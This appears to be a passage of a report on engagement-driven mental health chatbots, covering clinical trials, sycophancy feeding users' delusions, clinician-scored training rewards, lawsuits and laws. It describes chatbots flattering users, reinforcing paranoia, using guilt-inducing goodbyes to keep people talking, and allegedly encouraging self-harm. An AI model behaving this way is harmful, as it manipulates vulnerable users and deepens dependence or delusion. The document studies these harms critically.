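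Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by 51% on average among chatbot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved more than people on the waiting list. But the percentages compare people with their own starting scores, and people on waiting lists often get better too, so the chatbot's effect was probably smaller than these figures.

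On average, participants sent Therabot 260 messages and used it for 6.18 hours over 24 different days, or about 15 minutes on each day of use. Four typical 90-minute sessions on Chai would take about as long as participants spent using Therabot over the whole course of treatment.

People still became attached to Therabot. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, often started conversations themselves, and used it more in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, said the team hadn't expected people to treat the software almost like a friend. A strong bond is not evidence of manipulation, since one can form even when nobody has trained the system to produce it.

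Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's methods and how much from having something attentive to talk to. Heinz and colleagues say future trials should compare Therabot with another activity and with human therapy.

### Do purpose-built chatbots do better?

In a small trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment to the therapy app ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. On one of two depression questionnaires, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without a chatbot, by a little under half a standard deviation. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on the other depression questionnaire.

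The two chatbots did about equally well, but the study was designed to detect only very large differences, so they may not be equally good. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. ChatMind's sessions had more structure and some lasted half an hour, so fewer people may have finished because they took more effort. If so, this is a mild real example of the conflict, in which people stick with the less demanding chatbot.

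Results may differ with longer use. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. In the studies that *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* reviews, people used a chatbot for 3.6 weeks on average, and most of the studies combined it with some human support. In the invented example, a trial lasting 3.6 weeks would have favoured the reassuring policy.

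*Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) compared Wysa, a purpose-built chatbot, with Replika, a companion. Wysa presents itself as a mental health chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Replika presents itself as a companion that cares, although it also has sections on coaching and crises. Eight people who work in mental health or social care role-played one of their own clients for about 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot, in scenarios that included domestic violence, homelessness and suicidal thoughts.

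Participants reported low to medium trust in both Wysa and Replika, with no significant difference between the two. They found the support generic, thought some replies could cause harm, and worried that users might become dependent or be open to manipulation. These worries deserve attention, but the comparison can't show that Wysa is no safer than Replika, because it rested on seven pairs of scores and the participants had less than two years' experience on average. They also tried each chatbot too briefly to observe dependence, so they could only predict it.

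### What the makers say they optimise

Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded Woebot Health, distinguishes mental health chatbots from companion apps by the purpose of their relationship with the user. In the American Academy's collection, she argues that a mental health chatbot forms this relationship as a means to an end, because people who feel understood are more willing to do the hard work of therapy. In a companion app, she writes, "the relationship is the product", and the company often optimises it for retention, engagement or revenue. Darcy has a commercial interest in this distinction, but it does offer a way to check a product, by asking whether the company would count a user who got better and left as a success.

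Published descriptions of therapy chatbots mostly explain what the developers taught them, and none of the methods in the three examples here rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients, based on cognitive behavioral therapy. ChatMind gives a general language model instructions based on solution-focused therapy, which looks for small practical steps. Campellone and colleagues (2025) describe technical and conversational guardrails for a generative version of Woebot.

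Whatever a chatbot's training rewards, the company still has to choose which version to launch. Chai, Meta and OpenAI based that choice partly on how much people used each version. A therapy company could do the same, and Moylan and Doherty note that engagement has become an important measure of success for mental health chatbots too. A company could show whether it does this by publishing the measures it uses to choose which version to launch.

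### How a chatbot might make delusions worse

The most serious reports concern people who developed delusions, or whose delusions got worse, while talking to a chatbot for long periods. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a feedback loop. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Three factors can create a feedback loop in which a chatbot reinforces a user's suspicions. Training on human ratings makes the model agreeable. Each message also becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next reply, so the user's suspicions shape its answers even though its weights stay the same. And the user may be isolated, with few people around to disagree. In a 2025 preprint, Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one". Psychosis adds to the danger because it can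 make people draw confident conclusions from little evidence.

A simple equation, which is not from the paper, shows how the parts interact. Let $u_t$ be the strength of a user's false belief after $t$ conversations. The chatbot endorses the belief with strength $b\,u_t$, each unit of endorsement strengthens the belief by $a$, and contact with other people weakens it by a fraction $d$:

$$u_{t+1} = (1 + ab - d)\,u_t$$

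The belief fades if $d$ is greater than $ab$ and grows if it is smaller. If $ab$ is 0.10 and $d$ is 0.15, as it might be for someone with friends and a job, the belief shrinks to about a third of its original strength after 20 conversations. If the same person becomes isolated and $d$ falls to 0.05, the belief is 2.7 times as strong after 20 conversations. The chatbot behaves identically in both cases and only the person's circumstances differ, which may be why most people who talk to an agreeable chatbot come to no such harm.

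The loop doesn't require training on engagement, but such training could worsen it by making the chatbot more agreeable (a larger $b$) or by leading it to take up time the user would have spent with other people (a smaller $d$).

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of roughly 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. The simulated users ranged from calm to paranoid, and the chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a simulated user may be easier or harder to sway than a real person.

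Evidence from people who have been ill is mostly case reports. Two people who helped write the paper work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) cites clinical case series and reviews of press reports that include people with no history of psychosis.

Case reports can establish that something happens, but not how often or what caused it. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when Dohnány and colleagues wrote. If one in 10,000 of them developed psychosis in a given year for unrelated reasons, that would be 70,000 people, many of whom would probably tell the chatbot about their delusions. The order of events is also hard to establish, because heavy use can be an early symptom of mania. Someone who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and spend the night typing. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge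 that it is difficult to infer causes from such reports.

Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis by Mehta and colleagues of chat logs from people who had delusional episodes. It found that chatbots' earlier statements strongly influenced their later ones, so distorted ideas persisted beyond what the user had contributed. This supports one part of the loop, but the logs come only from people who became ill. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots concluded that it was still unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users.

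### Chats that will not end

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 adults in the United States who use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks, and some took part in focus groups and final interviews.

Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. One said she hadn't noticed until she wondered why a conversation had upset her so much. Sessions in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. Several complained that the chatbot kept asking questions after they had tried to stop, and one said it "won't let you have the last word". Another said its questions made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem. A man who had used a chatbot for hours at a time noticed something like withdrawal when he cut down.

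The paper's title calls this care "engagement-optimized", and the researchers write that these systems "are optimized for continuous engagement". They inferred this from the chatbots' behaviour, earlier research, and participants' own theories, such as one man's view that the companies were borrowing from social media. They had no access to training data, rewards or launch decisions, so the study doesn't show that the chatbots were optimised this way. One participant had read about manipulative goodbyes in character chatbots, which may have affected what she noticed.

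A chatbot might end with a question because it was rewarded for getting further messages, because raters found such questions helpful, or because it was instructed to be thorough. The paper acknowledges that some of the chatbots' habits are deliberate and others are a by-product of training. It also discloses that the researchers began with the view that existing rules for AI were inadequate, and that the sample was small and self-selected.

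The interviews are much better evidence of how the behaviour affects people who want to stop. They also show that recognising the flattery offers only limited protection. Participants called it "glazing" and wrote standing instructions against it, but some still felt drawn in by it, and correcting a chatbot is hardest when someone is distressed.

### When distress distorts the ratings

The experiments with simulated users suggested that training a chatbot on people's ratings can lead it to harm them. In mental health support, the problem someone needs help with can also affect how they judge the help. A person with health anxiety will sincerely give a thumbs-up to reassurance that maintains the anxiety, and a person with paranoia may mark down any reply that questions their belief in a plot against them.

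Tahseen, a psychiatrist, compares training chatbots on user ratings to *collusion*, the clinical term for accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it. The patient need not be lying, but one who fears detention in hospital may play down psychotic symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Clinicians therefore check what they hear against their own observations, relatives' accounts and the usual course of an illness. Training on ratings rewards agreement with users without any such check on their reliability.

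Some people may also be missing from the data. Tahseen suggests that severely depressed people are probably underrepresented in the text that models learn from, because they tend to withdraw. The same could apply to ratings. If 10% of users are severely depressed and rate replies a fifth as often as others do, they supply only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%, of the ratings. (These figures are invented, and Tahseen stresses that nobody has measured the effect in any training text.)

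Researchers affiliated with Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. However, users rate few conversations, and the ones they do rate may be extreme. The study also couldn't confirm that anyone's beliefs had become less accurate.

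Symptom questionnaires only partly avoid the problem, since they also rely on what people say about themselves. They are still better than a thumbs-up because they cover particular symptoms over the past two weeks, not opinions of the chatbot. But if a company rewarded a chatbot for improving users' scores, it could learn to persuade people that they felt better.

### Rewards defined by clinicians

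Another approach is to let clinicians decide what counts as a good conversation. Google researchers tried this for the first interview with a psychiatric patient, in which a clinician gathers a history, considers possible diagnoses and assesses risk. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on conversations with simulated patients. These patients revealed important facts only if the model earned their trust and asked the right questions. The reward was

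$$R = 3\,R_{\text{clinical}} - F_{\text{crit}} - F_{\text{red}} - E$$

kept between −6 and 3. $R_{\text{clinical}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for diagnosis, management, rapport, history-taking and notes. $F_{\text{crit}}$ and $F_{\text{red}}$ are penalties for the worst error in each of two groups. Recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient costs 3 points, and missing a warning sign or going along with an inappropriate relationship costs 2. $E$ covers technical errors and long conversations. It adds nothing for length below 30 turns, then rises to a full point at 40.

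Unlike Chai's reward, which favors extra conversation, this one penalizes it. Rapport alone also isn't enough for a high score. It has a weight of 2/11 in the version used for testing, so a chatbot with perfect rapport and nothing else would score 3 × 2/11 ≈ 0.55, and a single missed warning sign would lower that to −1.45.

The researchers then had 32 psychiatrists play patients, while 15 others read the transcripts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model scored higher than the original in 46 of 60 pairs of interviews. The table combines these interviews with tests on simulated patients:

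| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Good communication, as rated by the psychiatrists playing patients | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| At least one critical question left out (simulated patients) | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Urgency of a crisis underestimated (simulated patients designed to be difficult) | 30.5% | 12.9% |

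Rewarding clinical quality did not make the model cold, and human judges also found an improvement. But the model still underestimated the urgency of one in eight difficult cases, often because the patient had hidden a crisis behind a routine complaint. A filter on the model's replies can't catch this kind of error, because the harm comes from the model failing to ask a question.

Clinicians influenced the reward less than the phrase "clinician-defined" suggests. They helped design the scoring, but another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned the scores during training, and clinicians did not individually review the 48,243 psychiatric training cases. The model's scores correlated only moderately (about 0.58) with the psychiatrists' scores for the same transcripts, so they are still a proxy for the psychiatrists' judgment.

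The limit on length also did not hold when the trained model interviewed psychiatrists instead of simulated patients. It typically took 16 turns with the simulated patients but 60 with the psychiatrists, which would have earned the full penalty in training. The original model took 8 turns with both on the same cases. The reason for the increase is unclear because the two settings used different software as well as different patients, and the cases may have needed longer interviews. Still, the result suggests that a limit learned in simulation may not hold with people.

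A single interview isn't therapy, and no real patients took part. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that a system trained to get past people's guardedness could discover manipulative shortcuts. For the woman with health anxiety, though, scoring by clinicians would have one clear advantage over symptom scores, because a clinician can recognise the fortieth reassurance as a mistake the day it happens, rather than 12 weeks later.

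### The case for access

The realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no help. According to figures that Kuta and colleagues cite, only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, and only 8% do in poorer countries. Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Almost three quarters of the people who used Therabot were receiving no other treatment. For them, a waiting list is the right comparison, and Therabot did better than the waiting list.

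Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues explained why they kept using chatbots despite their doubts. One had stopped therapy because of the cost, another couldn't pay $200, and others didn't want to burden their friends. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, most of the 19 people interviewed about using generative chatbots for their mental health said that the chatbots had improved their lives, and one said she would not have survived in the same way without hers. These accounts come from people who chose to keep using a chatbot, so they can't show how often chatbots help, but they make the benefit hard to dismiss.

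Making chatbots colder or quicker to refuse would also harm people. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, quote a user who called a scripted mental health app "frustratingly dumb". Another said of being turned away by an AI after showing strong emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Laws that restrict AI therapy raise the same concern if they remove a service without providing another.

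Turkle argues that there is an alternative to AI therapy, because the money going into it could train many more professionals and rebuild places where people meet. That may be right as a policy, but it doesn't help someone who needs support tonight.

Human supervision is the usual compromise. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At the same rate, a million similar users would need about 142,000 safety interventions in eight weeks.

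## Lawsuits, laws and company rules on engagement-driven design

Dartmouth's researchers chose to supervise Therabot closely. Bereaved families, US states and legislators in several countries are now trying to establish what companies must do by law. Many of the lawsuits accuse chatbot companies of putting engagement ahead of safety, but the main legal claims don't depend on proving that accusation, and most of the laws don't forbid the practice.

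### Character.AI in court and in bankruptcy

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarises her allegations. He had sexual conversations with chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, and one of them encouraged him to engage exclusively with it. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. Another family sued in September 2025 over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta. According to a *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites, she had mentioned her suicidal intentions 55 times in the app, which never notified her parents.

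Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several such suits early in 2026. So no jury decided in those cases whether the chatbots had caused the harm, and no trial revealed how the company had trained them.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit brought by a state. The suit alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", and that the company keeps people on the app by creating new characters to meet demand. It also alleges that the chatbots' human-like manner draws out emotional responses to manipulate users. Its evidence includes app store reviews and a risk assessment by Common Sense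 Media, a children's advocacy group. These sources show how the product affects people but do not establish what reward the company trained it on.

Training matters to one of Kentucky's legal arguments. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that the law doesn't protect Character.AI, because the company controls the model's training, including its "reinforcement-learning protocols", and so produces the chatbots' words itself. For this argument, Kentucky has to show only that the company controls the training, not that it trained the model for a particular objective. The argument is weaker when a user wrote the character's description.

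Kentucky cites more than 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. That averages about 100 minutes a month per user, little more than one typical session on Chai. If the harm comes from heavy use, most of it must fall on a minority who chat far more than average.

Character.AI told *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". In November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18, although Kentucky says children can get around this with a false birthdate. In October 2026 the state released passages it had previously redacted, in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi tried the app for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026) and couldn't reproduce this behaviour. The alleged conversations took place in 2025, so the company may have fixed the problem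 since, or a short test may have missed it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that by early December it had agreed to sell the app, the brand, the AI models and users' chat data to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Disney would pay $20 million for a separate licence to some of the technology, without the app or the chats. A judge still has to approve the sale, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

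The attorneys general of 42 states and territories object to the transfer of the chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the data cover more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The states say the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier draft of the sale contract had left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

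The dispute is about privacy, but companies also need chat histories to optimise for engagement. Chai trained its reward model on logs of what users did after each reply, and a buyer could do the same with Character.AI's logs. The data also include risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. A buyer could use those scores to protect vulnerable people or to find out what keeps them talking, and the states say the deal does not restrict either use.

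### The states against OpenAI and Meta

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". It alleges that OpenAI wants longer conversations because they provide more training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. It also objects to ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default and, in Florida's view, draws people in by simulating a personal connection.

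The state's most detailed example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages to him.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT flattered Brooks and that OpenAI earned money from it, but not that OpenAI trained the model for that purpose. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but that count means little without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. It also cites the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, which found that heavier users were lonelier, but this was only a correlation. The New York Times reported that OpenAI picked a version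 of GPT-4o that users were more likely to return to daily, which is closer to direct evidence of optimising for engagement.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the primary charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to raise engagement and build dependency. A state could win on the primary charge by comparing OpenAI's promises with the product's behaviour, without establishing what any training reward measured.

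OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's list of safeguards, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Private plaintiffs make similar claims. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a suit on behalf of Rita Chesterton, who allegedly asked ChatGPT several times to stop ending its replies with questions or suggestions. According to the suit, it kept going back to the habit. People interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues complained of the same habit, which makes the allegation more believable but doesn't make the cause of the habit any clearer.

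All of these are allegations, and no court has yet ruled on the states' claims about engagement. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took this approach against Meta, suing over features such as infinite scroll and notifications, which they said kept young people on Facebook and Instagram compulsively. Meta settled with the states in August 2026 for $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI*. A settlement of that size gives other companies a reason to reconsider such features, but it doesn't establish that the features caused the alleged harm. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to show other plaintiffs how to sue chatbot companies, and to show legislators which alleged problems they might ban.

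### What the laws forbid

Legislators have targeted very different things. The table shows how six measures would apply to the chatbot invented at the start of this report, which tells a user it will be lonely when they go to bed.

| Measure | Date | Main target | The guilt-inducing goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Legal unless significant harm is likely |
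| China's rules on human-like AI services | Draft of December 2025 | Designing for dependence | Probably banned |
| New York's AI companion law | Applies since November 2025 | Missing safeguards | Legal |
| California's SB 243 | Applies since January 2026 | Missing safeguards | Legal |
| Washington State's House Bill 2225 | Start date of January 2027 | Particular techniques used on minors | Banned with minors |
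| Illinois's AI therapy law | Applies since August 2025 | Therapy without a clinician | Not covered, unless the service offers therapy |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. It applies when "the objective, or the effect" is to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so a regulator doesn't have to prove the company's intent. In its guidelines, the European Commission says manipulation can arise unintentionally when a system learns to game human feedback. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

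The ban is hard to apply because the technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An extra minute of conversation wouldn't count as significant harm, and most trials have found no average effect on wellbeing. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

China's draft comes closest to regulating the objective itself. It would forbid providers to make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers of emotional companionship would also have to let users leave easily, without obstruction, and a pop-up would have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. (The final wording may differ from the draft.)

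California and New York focus on safeguards. California's law covers chatbots capable of "meeting a user's social needs". Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires AI companions to tell people at least every three hours that they aren't human. California requires a similar message, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. A typical session on Chai lasts 90 minutes, so most of its users would finish before the three-hour message appeared.

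Washington's bill would require companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, including some that closely resemble those in the audit of farewells. The bill's list includes simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, and praising the user excessively to prolong use.

Illinois prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public unless it is "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". Clinicians may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The law would probably keep a product like Therabot, which clinicians helped build, off the market in Illinois. People there could still confide in ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as therapy, so the law could move some of them to a chatbot built without clinicians' help.

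### Outcomes, techniques or rewards

A ban on harmful outcomes, like the EU's, covers any tactic a system might learn, including ones nobody has thought of. But someone has to show that the system caused the harm or was likely to, which has been hard even in the studies of users with thousands of volunteers and random assignment.

Banning particular techniques is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot and read the reply. The weakness is that training will steer the chatbot towards the most effective tactic still allowed. In the farewell experiments, "one more thing" kept people writing longer than acting needy or trying to stop them from leaving did, so a chatbot trained to maximise messages would learn to use it anyway. A law against the other two tactics would not reduce the number of messages it receives.

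A ban on rewarding engagement would remove the incentive itself, and California considered something similar. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", but legislators removed that provision. Another bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of their safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it might end up banning minors from using such products altogether.

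A ban on engagement rewards would also be easy to avoid. A company could instead reward annotators' judgements, as Meta did, or thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did. Or it could train without any such signal and then launch whichever version people used most. But a broad ban could also cover health apps such as MiWaves.

Fines work differently, because they can act as the penalty for harm that engagement metrics lack. Chai reports annualised revenue of $100 million and has had about 1.4 million daily users. If each of them has one typical session of 150 messages a day, the company earns

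$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1{,}400{,}000 \times 150 \times 365} \approx \$0.0013$$

per message. The 1.2 extra messages from a guilt-inducing goodbye would then be worth about a sixth of a cent. SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If it covered such goodbyes, the expected cost would exceed the gain even if only one in 600,000 led to a successful claim. This is a rough estimate, and it leaves out any effect on whether people come back the next day. But it suggests that the law's coverage matters far more here than the size of the fines.

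### Could a regulator find the training objective?

Nobody can determine a chatbot's training objective from its replies. The farewell audit, for example, could not establish where the manipulative messages came from. The most useful power that regulators have and academic researchers lack is the power to demand records.

In June 2026 a coalition of states used that power against OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that a subpoena from New York's attorney general asked for documents on user engagement and retention, advertising and deep learning models. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the coalition has 42 members and also wants information on sycophancy. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026) that it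 was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously.

Training code and configuration files would show which signals entered the reward and how much weight each had. That would settle the question for a company like Chai. For a reward model trained on human judgements, the regulator would also need the annotators' instructions, because the code wouldn't show what they had been told to prefer.

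Records of launches are just as important, since a company can select for engagement without ever training on it. Suppose that a company denies doing so, but its records show that it chose the version with higher engagement in seven of eight A/B tests. If engagement had no connection with its choices, the chance of seven or more would be

$$\frac{8 + 1}{2^8} \approx 3.5\%$$

A regulator might find that suspicious, but the company could have produced the same record by picking the more accurate version each time, because better chatbots also tend to get more use. The most informative launches would be those where the evidence on engagement and quality conflicted, as when OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April update but its A/B tests looked good.

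Even a complete set of records shows only what the company rewarded, not what the chatbot learned from the reward. To find that out, the regulator would need the company to retrain the model without the suspect signal and compare the two versions. Retraining a large model is expensive, but repeating only the last stage of training would cost much less. None of the laws in the table requires such a test.

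### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they optimise

When OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 for advertising in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent using the chatbot. That promise matters more now because advertising gives the company a new reason to want longer conversations.

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. A version from October 2025 added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discouraged behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and OpenAI considers a user's instructions to be usually the clearest sign of what that person values. This approach handles Chesterton's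 complaint well, because she told ChatGPT to stop asking questions, but it is less helpful when someone sincerely keeps asking for reassurance about a headache.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is, and not because people feel a compulsion to return. Claude should avoid fostering reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, judged by whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic asks whether Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

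Both documents describe behaviour, and neither company publishes the full list of signals it rewards or the measures it uses to choose between versions. Anthropic says it uses the constitution in training, but a model can learn from it and from users' ratings at the same time, and outsiders can't see which has more influence.

In one clear case, a model departed from its specification. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 already included a rule against sycophancy, on the grounds that the assistant exists to help users, not flatter them. Two months later, OpenAI released the update that it had to withdraw for flattery. The company probably meant what it wrote, but the rewards and the launch decision worked against the rule.

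Outsiders now have somewhat better evidence, such as the emotional reliance scores in OpenAI's safety reports, but OpenAI designs and runs those tests itself. Independent researchers can test the finished models to see whether they follow the published rules in the situations tested. The results would not show whether a model was trained on engagement, because a model rewarded for engagement may still follow the rules, and a model may also learn to break them from novels in its training data.

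If a company publicly promises customers that it doesn't optimise for time spent, and a subpoena turns up a launch decision based on time spent, a state can bring an ordinary deception case without having to prove that anybody became lonelier. A cautious company could respond by promising less, which would be a pity, since its own staff can also appeal to those promises.

### Free speech and the user's choice

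Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects their chatbots' output, as Character.AI did in the Garcia case. Character.AI also invoked its users' right to receive that output. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider the question.

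In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority wrote that a social media platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed. The majority did not decide whether this also holds for feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", which fairly describes a ranking system trained only on engagement. A company that optimises purely for engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than one that edits according to its own views.

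A law against chatbots feigning loneliness would restrict particular words because of their emotional content, and a court may well treat that as censorship. Banning training on the number of messages a user sends would instead restrict a design method and leave the company free to write a needy character by hand. Disclosure rules like New York's interfere less with what a chatbot can write, though they force the company to deliver a message.

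Adults may also want what these laws discourage. Some people enjoy a jealous character, just as others enjoy novels about jealous lovers, and many users who found GPT-4o warm protested when OpenAI took it away. A regulator who decides that their attachment is unhealthy overrules their judgement about their own lives. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on people's average emotional health, which doesn't give the regulator much support.

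This objection is strongest when people know what they are choosing. Someone who creates a possessive boyfriend character has asked to hear "don't go", but someone whose chatbot learned to say it because it kept other users typing has not, and probably can't find out why the chatbot says it. A company could respect both people by leaving such behaviour off unless the user turns it on, and by ending the conversation when the user says goodbye.
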